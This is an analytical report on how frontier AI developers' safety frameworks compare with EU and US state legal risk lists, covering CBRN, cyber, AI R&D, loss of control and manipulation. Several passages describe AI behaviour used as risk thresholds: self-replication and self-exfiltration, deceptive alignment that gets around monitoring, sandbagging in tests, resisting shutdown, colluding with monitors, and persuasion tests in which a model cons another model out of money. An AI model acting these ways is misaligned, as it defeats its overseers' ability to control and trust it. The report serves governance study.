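# Gaps between AI developers' safety frameworks and the risk domains the law requires

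## What a safety framework covers, what the law requires, and how the two can differ

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer names the severe risks it tests its models for and the safeguards it will apply when a model reaches a stated level of ability. The first appeared in September 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, the non-profit that introduced the idea. The twelve include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon.

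Safety frameworks began as voluntary policies, and each company chose which risks to cover. Starting in 2025, governments also specified risks, first the European Union in a Code of Practice and then California, New York and Illinois in statutes. The companies' lists and the legal lists agree fairly well on biological weapons and cyberattacks. They agree much less on manipulation of the public, nuclear and radiological weapons, models that escape their developer's control, and AI systems that do AI research. How much a mismatch matters depends on its type and on which law applies.

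### How a framework works

Most frameworks have four parts: risk domains, capability thresholds, evaluations and safeguards. A risk domain is a class of danger that the framework treats as one unit, such as cyber offence. A capability threshold is the level of ability in that domain at which the framework requires further safeguards. Evaluations are the tests a developer runs to find out whether a model has reached the threshold. Safeguards are the protections the developer must have in place if the model has reached it, or if the developer can't tell.

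Biological and chemical weapons are a useful example because nearly every developer covers them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2 of the company's voluntary policy, sets two thresholds for them. A model reaches the lower one, "High", if it gives a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The help must go beyond what that person could get from unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. This baseline excludes what a search engine of that year would have supplied, so the threshold measures what the AI model adds. A model reaches the upper threshold, "Critical", if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, with tools and equipment attached, it carries out the whole engineering or synthesis cycle for a biological threat without human intervention.

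OpenAI cannot test the High threshold directly, since that would mean watching novices try to build weapons, so it tests proxies. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document that the company wrote to meet its legal duties, describes evaluations with performance levels set in advance. Some of these tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a strong result doesn't establish that it has, so OpenAI also weighs evidence from outside evaluators and expert red-teaming (specialists trying to draw dangerous behaviour out of the model). It has sometimes treated a model as having reached the threshold because it could not rule that out. OpenAI gives priority to biological tests because biological threats are potentially more severe than chemical ones, and it uses the results as indicators of chemical risk too.

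At the High level, OpenAI must have security controls that meet a stated standard, and it must have protections against misuse before it releases the model outside the company. At the Critical level, it must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

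Other developers use similar systems under other names. Google DeepMind has "Critical Capability Levels", Amazon has "Critical Capability Thresholds", and Microsoft grades each capability from low to critical. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies, including those of all seven companies named above.

Everything downstream depends on the choice of domains. If a danger is not a domain in the framework, the framework sets no threshold for it, schedules no test and puts no condition on release. OpenAI is unusually explicit about how it chooses. A danger becomes a "Tracked Category", its term for a domain with thresholds and required safeguards, only if it meets five criteria:

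- There is a plausible causal path from the AI capability to severe harm.
- OpenAI can measure the capability, with tests that track the potential for that harm.
- The harm would be severe, which for OpenAI means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- The harm is "net new", meaning that nobody could bring it about at that scale or cost with pre-existing tools.
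- The harm is immediate, or nobody could feasibly remedy it.

A serious danger can still fail one of these criteria. It fails the last if the harm builds slowly and society can repair it, and the second if nobody yet knows how to test for it. OpenAI lists some of the dangers that fall short as "Research Categories", which it studies without setting binding thresholds. This describes version 2, and OpenAI was preparing another version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

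### What the law requires

The EU AI Act places special duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", currently those trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, these providers must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. The definition of "systemic risk" in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, an annotated copy of the provision, covers effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, which is too broad to tell developers which domains to test.

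Signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 is voluntary, but a company that signs must always assess four "specified" risks: CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

Sources differ on the legal effect of signing the Code. CSET (2025), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, says signatories receive a "presumption of conformity", under which regulators assume that they comply with the Act. But *Article 55* of the Act attaches that presumption to European harmonised standards, which are formal technical standards, and requires a provider that follows neither a standard nor an approved code to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". The safer reading is that the Code is a recognised way of showing compliance, but that signing it does not settle whether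 a company complies. Companies that don't sign are still subject to the Act, including Meta, which said in July 2025 that it would not sign. A signatory that leaves out one of the four risks departs from its own commitment, while a company outside the Code has to persuade the Commission that its approach is adequate without that domain.

In the United States, three states impose these duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies most fully to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as the risk of mass death, injury or property damage from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, acts without meaningful human oversight to commit a cyberattack or serious crime, or evades control.

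New York's RAISE Act adopts that definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. California requires developers to describe how they "approach" each required item, while New York requires them to describe "in detail" how they "handle" it.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which uses the same concept of catastrophic risk but adds a yearly audit by an independent third party. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins' client alert *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), both the audit requirement and the duty to publish a framework start on January 1, 2028.

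The European Code and California's SB 53 differ in how strictly they treat a risk domain that a framework omits. The Code prescribes the four risks and asks signatories to set measurable tiers for each risk they identify, including at least one tier that the model has not reached, though signatories still decide how much risk is acceptable. SB 53 asks a developer to describe the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer" (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) says that the bill prescribes no particular standards and that developers need only explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. If that reading is right, a developer could state in its framework that it has no threshold for nuclear weapons, for example, and still satisfy the duty to publish.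 However, the committee's analysis doesn't bind courts, and the statute separately forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages these risks.

Some developers have responded by writing a compliance framework, a second safety framework meant to meet a legal duty, in addition to the voluntary policy they already had. OpenAI published its compliance framework on May 28, 2026, and in the announcement OpenAI (2026) called its older, voluntary Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach. The compliance framework also sets a lower threshold for harm, counting risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. The lower figures come from the California statute.

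### Five kinds of gap

Frameworks and legal lists fail to match in five ways:

- A domain is missing altogether. METR's December 2025 list for Amazon's framework has CBRN weapons, cyber operations and automated AI R&D (AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems), and no harmful manipulation.
- A domain is narrower than the legal one. Meta's framework in the same comparison covers chemical and biological risks without radiological and nuclear ones.
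- A domain has a name in the framework but no binding threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists nuclear and radiological threats as a Research Category, so no stated level of ability makes safeguards mandatory.
- A domain is in the compliance framework and absent from the voluntary policy. OpenAI covers harmful manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework, while the Preparedness Framework has it as neither a Tracked nor a Research Category.
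- The gap runs in reverse, and the developer covers a domain that the law does not name. Automated AI R&D is among the three most common domains in METR's comparison, yet it is not one of the Code's four specified risks or part of the state definition of catastrophic risk.

A single omission can belong to more than one of these kinds, and OpenAI's treatment of manipulation is the clearest example. Its compliance framework sets out three tiers of rising capability for each of cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control. For harmful manipulation it has only a paragraph, in which OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. Someone comparing tables of contents would count the domain as covered, even though the framework sets no level of manipulation ability that triggers a safeguard.

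A developer can also omit a threshold for considered reasons. OpenAI's reasons for not publishing a nuclear threshold are that the expertise needed to build a working weapon is classified, that fissile material and specialised equipment are hard to get, and that nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. These reasons are decent for nuclear weapons but much weaker for radiological ones. OpenAI groups the two together in the same passage and gives no argument specific to radiological weapons.

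Covering a risk that the law does not require does a developer no legal harm, and the developer can partly close this gap by classifying the risk under a domain the law does require. OpenAI's compliance framework places self-improvement, its name for automated AI R&D, under the legal heading of loss of control. It describes the self-improvement part of its loss-of-control tiers as settled and the rest as exploratory.

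Whether an omission counts as a gap also depends on which list of risks the framework is compared with. A framework that omits harmful manipulation falls short of the Code but not of the California, New York and Illinois laws, because their definition does not include manipulation. All four cover loss of control, so a framework that omits it falls short of each.

### Frameworks and usage policies

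A developer may address a risk in other ways even if its safety framework leaves that domain out. Usage policies prohibit certain uses of a model, content rules determine which requests the model should refuse, and product safeguards include software that flags abuse and staff who investigate it. OpenAI says in a footnote to its Preparedness Framework that its wider "safety stack" addresses a broad spectrum of risks, many of them below the framework's severity threshold.

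A company could try to prevent election interference by banning influence operations in its terms of use, searching its traffic for them and closing the accounts responsible, without mentioning manipulation in its safety framework. But it would not have committed to measuring how good each new model is at manipulating people, or to holding back a model that is too good at it. A usage policy restricts what customers do after release, while a framework also restricts what the developer does, much of it before release. SB 53 makes a similar distinction by placing thresholds and mitigations in the published framework and restrictions on use in a separate transparency report for each new model.

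A usage policy works better as a substitute in some domains than in others. It works best against misuse, where the developer has customers to bind and traffic to monitor. It does little against loss of control, because it binds customers rather than the model, and the danger can arise inside the company before any customer has access. It is also less effective when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run it, because anyone can then run the model on their own machines and the developer can no longer see most of what people do with it.

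The substitute looks most plausible for manipulation, which is also the domain where the Code is least flexible. Monitoring and account bans may well catch many influence operations, but they do not produce the measurable tiers that the Code requires. A signatory could therefore help reduce the risk and still not meet that part of its commitment.

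## The risks developers chose to cover before any law applied, 2023 to early 2025

Before August 2025, no law in the European Union or the United States specified which dangers AI developers had to test their models for, so each company drew up its own list. By the end of March 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had all published one, and no two were the same. Some of the differences reflect what each company thought it could measure, and others come from how it defined a catastrophe.

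### Anthropic, September 2023

Anthropic (2023) published the first safety framework, version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, on September 19, 2023. The policy named two sources of catastrophe. The first was misuse, the deliberate use of a model to cause large-scale harm, for example with CBRN weapons or cyberattacks. The second was "autonomy and replication", where a model spreads and acts against its designers' intent, which could be catastrophic even if nobody meant to misuse it. In the law's later terms, the policy covered CBRN, cyber offence and a form of loss of control.

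Manipulation of the public was not on the list, largely because of how Anthropic defined catastrophic risk. The definition covered only events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. In a footnote, Anthropic described "broader societal processes where AI may play an indirect role" as important but out of scope, and it left misinformation, bias and toxicity to its other safety work. A campaign that swings an election is hard to fit into this definition, however large its eventual effects, because the damage comes through the choices of voters and then of the government they elect.

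Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which it loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help.

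Only replication had a numerical test. Anthropic listed five sample tasks, each taking a human expert roughly 2 to 8 hours. One was to build a worm that would spread a language-model agent across poorly secured machines. Another was to set up a working imitation of Anthropic's API to steal customers' access keys. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it met the threshold if it passed half of the tasks. Anthropic had no finished tests for misuse. It was developing evaluations for biological weapons first and expected to develop them for other CBRN threats and for cyberattacks later.

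Anthropic also chose risks partly by whether it could test for them. It wrote that it had focused its evaluations on the catastrophes it thought most likely to arise first and for which it expected to be able to design reasonable assessments. OpenAI adopted a similar criterion, measurability, in 2025.

Two revisions then changed the list considerably. In version 2.0, of October 15, 2024, Anthropic replaced the replication threshold with a "checkpoint". Reaching a checkpoint prompts more testing and faster preparation but does not by itself trigger stronger safeguards. Anthropic had concluded that replication abilities at the level it first considered would not call for ASL-3 protections. The same version added a threshold for automated AI R&D because, Anthropic said, rapid advances could outpace its ability to evaluate them. In 2023, Anthropic had mentioned automated AI R&D only as a guess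 about what ASL-4 might involve.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.1, took effect on March 31, 2025, and set capability thresholds in only two domains, CBRN weapons and AI R&D. It listed cyber operations separately, among capabilities that needed investigation. Anthropic promised to test for cyber capabilities but set no threshold, partly because the same abilities might help defenders enough to make stronger safeguards unnecessary. In a footnote, Anthropic recognised the potential risks of persuasion but called the capability "not yet sufficiently understood" to include in its commitments.

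Anthropic, which had begun with cyberattacks and self-replication, now had a threshold for neither. It still partly covered loss of control. If a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company would have to make a case that it had reduced the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals to acceptable levels. Because this requirement depended on skill at AI research, a model that was good at evading its overseers but mediocre at research would not have triggered it.

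### OpenAI, December 2023

OpenAI (2023) published the beta version of its Preparedness Framework on December 18, 2023. The framework covered four categories of risk, each graded from low to critical: cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or below with safeguards in place, and would continue developing it only if it scored high or below.

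Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI chose its categories by looking for the smallest set of "tripwires" that would have to be present for any catastrophic scenario it could reasonably envision. A capability could therefore belong on the list because catastrophes tend to depend on it, even if it does no mass harm directly. For example, OpenAI described model autonomy as a prerequisite for self-improvement, for acquiring resources and for self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself out of its developer's systems. The critical level for autonomy covered models that could survive and replicate in the wild, escape under prevailing security, or conduct AI research fully autonomously.

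The tripwire principle also allowed OpenAI to include persuasion, a category that included tests of deception and social engineering. OpenAI graded it against human-made content, starting from the persuasive effect of a low-quality article. Including persuasion gave the 2023 framework a category corresponding to each of the four risks that the EU Code of Practice specified nineteen months later. None of the other six developers had categories corresponding to all four in March 2025.

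OpenAI's CBRN category set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI later moved the radiological and nuclear ones to its Research Categories. Its reasoning for that move had already appeared in 2023, when it wrote that help for people with only basic training was especially worrying for biological and chemical threats because these have less demanding material requirements.

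OpenAI called its risk levels speculative and its list of risk categories "almost certainly not exhaustive". It made its Preparedness team responsible for finding "unknown unknowns" and arguing for new categories.

### Google DeepMind, May 2024

Google DeepMind (2024) announced its *Frontier Safety Framework* on May 17, 2024. Version 1.0 set initial Critical Capability Levels in four domains: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning R&D. Unlike OpenAI's list, it gave AI research its own domain, covered biological threats but not chemical, radiological or nuclear ones, and did not cover persuasion.

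Google DeepMind (2025) rearranged these domains in version 2.0 of its framework, dated February 4, 2025. Excerpts in the March 2025 edition of METR's comparison show that the biosecurity domain had expanded to cover all CBRN risks, and that levels for "deceptive alignment" had replaced the separate autonomy domain. METR describes deceptive alignment as a model appearing to share its developers' objectives while they monitor it, but secretly pursuing conflicting ones.

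Google DeepMind measured this danger by a model's "instrumental reasoning". At level 1, the model understands its own situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. The response is an automated system that monitors the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) for signs of this. At level 2, the company cannot rule out the danger even with monitoring. Google DeepMind had no safeguard for this level and listed it as future work. It still had a threshold aimed fairly directly at loss of control, which most other developers lacked at the time.

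### What the Seoul commitments asked for

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their first frameworks on their own initiative. METR noted in August 2024 that they were the only signatories to have published detailed policies before the AI summit in Seoul that May. The other four developers wrote theirs after promising to at the summit.

On May 21, 2024, sixteen companies, including all seven developers (Google signed for Google DeepMind), accepted the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each undertook to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France. The framework had to:

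- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the company adequately mitigated them;
- explain how the company decided on those thresholds, with specific examples of intolerable situations;
- say how the company would keep risks within the thresholds, and what it would do if a model exceeded them.

Under the voluntary commitments, a company would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

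The commitments left the choice of domains to each company. The text names no domains and does not define "severe risks". It suggests taking advice from "trusted actors", including home governments "as appropriate", but gives none of them a veto. Tech Monitor reported at the time that each firm would define severe risks in its own framework and that the parties had not agreed on a common, precise definition of the thresholds. Companies had to explain only the thresholds they set, so a framework with one well-explained threshold for biological weapons and no mention of cyberattacks would arguably have complied with the commitments as written.

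The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* reports that 27 nations agreed to work together on shared thresholds for severe risks, such as AI helping someone build biological or chemical weapons. But the seven frameworks that companies published around the Paris summit in February 2025 still differed in the domains they covered, and Meta's was the narrowest.

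### Meta's two domains and six outcomes

Meta (2025) published its Frontier AI Framework on February 3, 2025, citing the Seoul commitments. It covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Most developers began with a capability and asked what harm it could do. Meta began with "catastrophic outcomes" it wanted to prevent and worked backwards to the capabilities that would enable them. There were six:

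- **Cyber 1:** a model automates the whole process of breaking into a corporate-scale network that follows best security practice.
- **Cyber 2:** a model automatically finds and reliably exploits critical, previously unknown flaws in popular, well-secured software before defenders can find and patch them.
- **Cyber 3:** long-running scams, automated at scale, do widespread economic damage to individuals or companies.
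- **Chemical and biological 1:** people with low or moderate skill gain access to known biological and chemical weapons of medium impact.
- **Chemical and biological 2:** highly skilled people gain access to high-impact biological weapons equivalent to known agents.
- **Chemical and biological 3:** highly skilled people develop high-impact biological weapons with new capabilities.

For each outcome, Meta described at least one "threat scenario", an essential part of the path to the outcome that Meta could simulate in a test. If a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta could not mitigate the risk, the model reached the critical threshold and Meta would stop development. If the model gave significant help without enabling the scenario, Meta would not release it. Meta could release any model below that level.

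Meta included a risk only if it was plausible, catastrophic, "net new", and immediate or beyond remedy. It counted an outcome as plausible only if it could simulate part of the path leading to that outcome. Meta said it was selective because it wanted to concentrate on the most urgent outcomes instead of spreading its efforts across "a wide range of theoretical risks" that the technology it was building might not plausibly present. It also said that the framework did not reflect every risk it assessed. Two months later, OpenAI adopted criteria very similar to Meta's and added a fifth, measurability.

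This is a reasonable way to set priorities, and Meta explained its choice more fully than the Seoul commitments required. But it did not say which criterion each excluded danger failed, so readers have to guess. Election manipulation probably fails the last criterion because its harm builds slowly. The exclusion of nuclear weapons is harder to explain. A new group acquiring one would be catastrophic, immediate and new, so Meta presumably considered this implausible, but it did not make that argument.

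Meta's method was unlikely to identify loss of control as a danger, however severe it might be. Meta defined a threat scenario as a description of how "threat actors" might use a model to bring about a catastrophe, and a model that escapes its developer's control without anyone directing it has no threat actor. Meta said its evaluations would account for two related capabilities. It included automated AI R&D because it could enhance a model's other abilities, and deception because it could make test results unreliable, but it set no threshold for either.

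Version 1.1 of the framework kept the same two domains and the same six outcomes that METR quoted in March 2025, and Meta still describes it as a first iteration. But Meta left room to add outcomes in "entirely novel risk domains", and it added loss of control in April 2026.

### xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

The other three frameworks were closer to the earlier ones. According to METR, xAI's was still a draft, dated February 20, 2025 in its file name. It addressed the broad categories of loss of control and malicious use, which included CBRN weapons and major cyber weapons.

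xAI planned to rely on numerical benchmarks more than most developers did, but it had not settled the numbers. The draft gave its biological thresholds as "X%" with an example beside each, such as 15% on a virology test where expert virologists average 22.1%. On loss of control, xAI listed properties that could make a model harder to control, among them deception and power-seeking, and acknowledged that its plans for evaluation and mitigation were "not yet fully developed". It had named the domain without any working threshold for it.

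Microsoft tracked CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and "advanced autonomy" in its Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI later used the same name for a separate document). Advanced autonomy mostly meant the ability to work unaided for long stretches. A model reached the high level if it could complete a range of general tasks equivalent to several days of human labour, or nearly all coding tasks at expert level. It reached the critical level if it could fully automate AI R&D at a fraction of the cost of human researchers. In METR's excerpts, neither level depends on whether the model would resist correction or could hide what it was doing, so advanced autonomy only partly overlaps with loss of control.

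Amazon set one critical threshold in each of three domains: CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and automated AI R&D. It treated automated AI R&D as dangerous mainly because of the models it could produce. A model would cross that threshold if it could replace human researchers and fully automate the creation of models that pose severe risks, such as models that speed up work on CBRN weapons or cyberattacks.

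Even developers that covered the same domain did not necessarily measure the same thing. All of them asked in some form how much a model adds to what people can already do, but they used different baselines. Anthropic compared its models with the online resources of 2023, and its original policy excluded other companies' language models from the baseline. Amazon compared its models with other publicly available research and tools. Meta defined uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a task, as experiments whose control group has access to textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. A fixed baseline like Anthropic's keeps the threshold in place, but under one like Meta's, every capable model that another company releases makes it harder for the next model to count as dangerous.

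### The seven lists on March 31, 2025

The table combines METR's March 2025 comparison with the frameworks of the first four developers.

| Developer | CBRN weapons | Cyber offence | Automated AI R&D | Loss of control | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.1) | Threshold | Under assessment, no threshold | Threshold | Autonomy checkpoint, no separate threshold | Footnote only |
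| OpenAI (beta) | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold, within model autonomy | Threshold, within model autonomy | Threshold, as persuasion |
| Google DeepMind (version 2.0) | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold, as deceptive alignment | None |
| Meta | Threshold, chemical and biological only | Threshold | Enabling capability only | None | None |
| xAI (draft) | Example thresholds | Named, as major cyber weapons | None | Named, plans unfinished | None |
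| Microsoft | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold, within advanced autonomy | Partial, within advanced autonomy | None |
| Amazon | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | None | None |

All seven developers covered biological and chemical weapons, although xAI's numbers were only examples. All seven also named cyber offence, but Anthropic had not set a threshold for it. Every developer except Meta included nuclear and radiological weapons.

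Five of the seven had a threshold for automated AI R&D, more than had one for loss of control. METR's rationale for including it is that a model that automates AI research could produce dangerous capabilities faster than people can put oversight and safeguards in place. Several of these companies could define AI R&D more concretely than loss of control. Microsoft and Amazon could describe what full automation of research would look like, while xAI, which had made loss of control central to its draft, could not yet say how it would test for it.

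Only Google DeepMind had a separate threshold for a model deceiving its overseers, and only OpenAI had one for persuasion. When OpenAI removed that category in April 2025, none of the seven developers had a threshold for manipulation.

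## OpenAI's removal of persuasion, April 2025

OpenAI removed the persuasion category from its Preparedness Framework in version 2, released on April 15, 2025, after sixteen months. It said persuasion did not fit its new criteria but did not say which of the five persuasion failed. OpenAI had good reasons to doubt its persuasion tests, and those reasons could justify removing the thresholds, but they don't explain why it also left persuasion off its list of risks to research.

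### How OpenAI graded persuasion

OpenAI's original *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded a model's persuasive ability by the kind of human-made content it could replace. Strong persuasion, such as through a one-to-one conversation or a highly polished podcast, is rare because it usually takes a lot of human effort. A model could produce anything up to its own level at almost no cost, so each grade described what might happen if content of that quality became nearly free.

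| Grade | What the model can produce | OpenAI's reason for the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Content about as persuasive as a low-quality article | Such articles are already common and have little impact |
| Medium | Content about as persuasive as an op-ed in a reputable news source, or a conversation with a typical person | Campaigns, marketers and scammers would gain the equivalent of a large, very cheap, moderately skilled workforce |
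| High | Content about as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" | It could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | Content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest | It would be a weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

OpenAI did not define a "country-wide change agent". Presumably it meant someone who can move opinion across a nation, such as the leader of a mass movement, but that gives testers little to measure. The critical grade described a superhuman ability. In a tweet quoted in The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted that AI would reach superhuman persuasion "well before" superhuman general intelligence.

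In a worked example, OpenAI grades a newly trained model high in persuasion. It withholds the model until safeguards lower the grade to medium, and it tightens security against thieves, who in this case would probably include foreign disinformation groups.

OpenAI also sketched some tests. In two of them, a model would try to change people's political opinions through articles or long conversations with a digital "friend". In others, it would try to get someone to do something, such as donate to charity, enter a password on a phishing site, approve a subtly dangerous proposal at a biology laboratory, or copy OpenAI's own model weights to a new location. The category thus combined mass persuasion with the deception of particular people, and OpenAI treated the two differently in 2025.

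### The ratings OpenAI gave its models

OpenAI publishes a system card, a report on testing and safety, with its major models. The *GPT-4o System Card* (August 2024) rated the model borderline medium for persuasion and low in the other three categories. A model's overall rating was its highest rating in any category, so persuasion alone made GPT-4o a medium-risk model.

OpenAI tested text by comparing GPT-4o's articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers, measuring how each changed participants' opinions on selected political topics. The AI material was not more persuasive overall, but it outperformed the human articles in three of twelve cases. This result put text marginally into the medium risk category under thresholds OpenAI had registered in advance.

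For the larger voice study, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states where forecasters considered the Senate race safe, presumably to avoid affecting a close contest. Participants listened to an audio clip or held a conversation, with either a human or the model speaking. The model's clips shifted hypothetical party preferences 78% as much as the human clips did, and its conversations 65% as much as the human conversations. A week later the effects were close to zero, at 0.8% for the model's conversations and −0.72% for its clips. OpenAI rated the persuasion risk from voice as low.

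Both models that OpenAI assessed in February 2025 scored medium for persuasion. One was deep research, a system that browses the web and writes long reports, and the other was GPT-4.5. OpenAI now relied on three quicker tests:

- **ChangeMyView** used posts from a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. Human evaluators rated the persuasiveness of replies by models and by people on a scale of 1 to 5. According to OpenAI's *Deep research System Card*, a random reply from deep research or another recent model had roughly an 80–90% chance of being rated above a random human reply.
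- **MakeMePay** had the model play a con artist and GPT-4o play a person who had just received $100. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* reports that GPT-4.5 obtained a payment in 57% of conversations, often by asking for only two or three dollars. Deep research obtained payments less often, in 36% of conversations, but extracted more money in total.
- **MakeMeSay** had the model try to get GPT-4o to say a secret codeword without becoming suspicious. GPT-4.5 won 72% of the games and deep research 24%.

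These tests were further from the danger OpenAI had described than the GPT-4o studies were. In ChangeMyView, evaluators judged how persuasive a reply was, but nobody measured whether it changed their minds. In the other two tests, the target was another AI model. It is hard to see how getting GPT-4o to give up a few dollars could show whether a model was as persuasive as a country-wide change agent.

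OpenAI recognised part of the problem in both system cards, where it said it was reconsidering how to assess persuasion because the real-world risk also depends on how someone personalises the content, distributes it at scale and presents it over time. The influence operations OpenAI had detected on its platform often involved repeated exposure or emotional reliance, which a single reply on a forum can't reproduce. OpenAI also noted that deep research was slow and expensive to run, so anyone planning a mass campaign would probably choose another model.

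### What version 2 tracked and what it only researched

Seven weeks after the GPT-4.5 card, OpenAI replaced its 2023 risk categories. To be tracked, a capability now had to create a risk that was plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI said in a footnote that Meta's framework had partly informed these criteria. Three Tracked Categories remained: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

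OpenAI also dropped the low and medium grades because they had not affected its decisions. In cybersecurity, a model now reaches the High threshold if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks when given only a goal.

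A model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement if its effect, compared with 2024, is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can act as a superhuman AI research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

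OpenAI's requirements for a model that reaches High differ by category. For cybersecurity, it requires security controls, protections against misuse before outside release, and protections against a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) before large-scale use inside the company. For self-improvement, it requires only the security controls.

OpenAI also reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. To do so, it would have to conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

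OpenAI placed five Research Categories below the Tracked Categories. It said these either need more work before anyone can measure them rigorously, or do no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards for a tracked risk. OpenAI describes its responses to these categories as "potential".

| Research Category | What the model could do | Potential response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carry out a long series of actions without human direction, enough for something like a serious cyberattack | Require a report on misalignment safeguards if the model is High or Critical in a tracked category |
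| Sandbagging | Perform differently in tests than in real use | Find tests that overcome this, or assume the model is as capable as it might plausibly be |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources | Turn this into a Tracked Category |
| Undermining safeguards | Deceive its overseers, collude with monitoring models or sabotage protections | Require safeguards that withstand this, if the model is High or Critical in a tracked category |
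| Nuclear and radiological | Help create a radiological threat, or help someone develop or obtain a nuclear one undetected | Strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government |

OpenAI was still testing for nuclear and radiological risk in February, two months before it moved that risk to this lower group. It gave deep research 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering and 87 harder ones on expert knowledge, and the system scored 74% on the harder set. OpenAI concluded that the system could not meaningfully help anyone build nuclear or radiological weapons, but cautioned that it had used no classified information and so could not test every step. The 87 harder questions already covered the design of devices that disperse radioactive material and the theft of medical radioactive sources, so OpenAI had at least the beginnings of a radiological test when it dropped the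 threshold.

The new list also weakened OpenAI's coverage of loss of control because replication no longer has a threshold. In 2023, replication could give a model a critical grade.

### Which criterion does persuasion fail?

OpenAI explained its removal of persuasion in one short paragraph. It ended by saying that the framework covers frontier risks that meet "a specific definition of severe harms", and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". Testing persuasion against each criterion narrows down what OpenAI could have meant.

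In 2023, OpenAI described several ways persuasion could lead to severe harm. The path from a swung election to mass casualties is long and uncertain, but it is much shorter from a deceived biology laboratory. Persuasion probably meets the plausibility criterion, and OpenAI did not argue otherwise.

Persuasion does poorly on the measurability criterion, because OpenAI had just said that its tests missed much of what makes persuasion dangerous in practice. But under version 2, a serious risk that is hard to measure can still be a Research Category. Poor measurability would therefore explain why persuasion lost its thresholds, but not why it is on neither list.

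Of its criteria, OpenAI comes closest to citing severity as the reason it removed persuasion. A manipulated election might not kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, at least not in a way that investigators could trace to the model. However, OpenAI included persuasion in 2023, when its threshold was nearly the same: hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severe harm to "many individuals".

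OpenAI's bigger change was to drop its "tripwire" principle, under which persuasion could qualify as one step towards a disaster. Version 2 requires a plausible way for the capability area itself to create severe harm, which makes it easier to exclude a capability that mostly contributes to other dangers.

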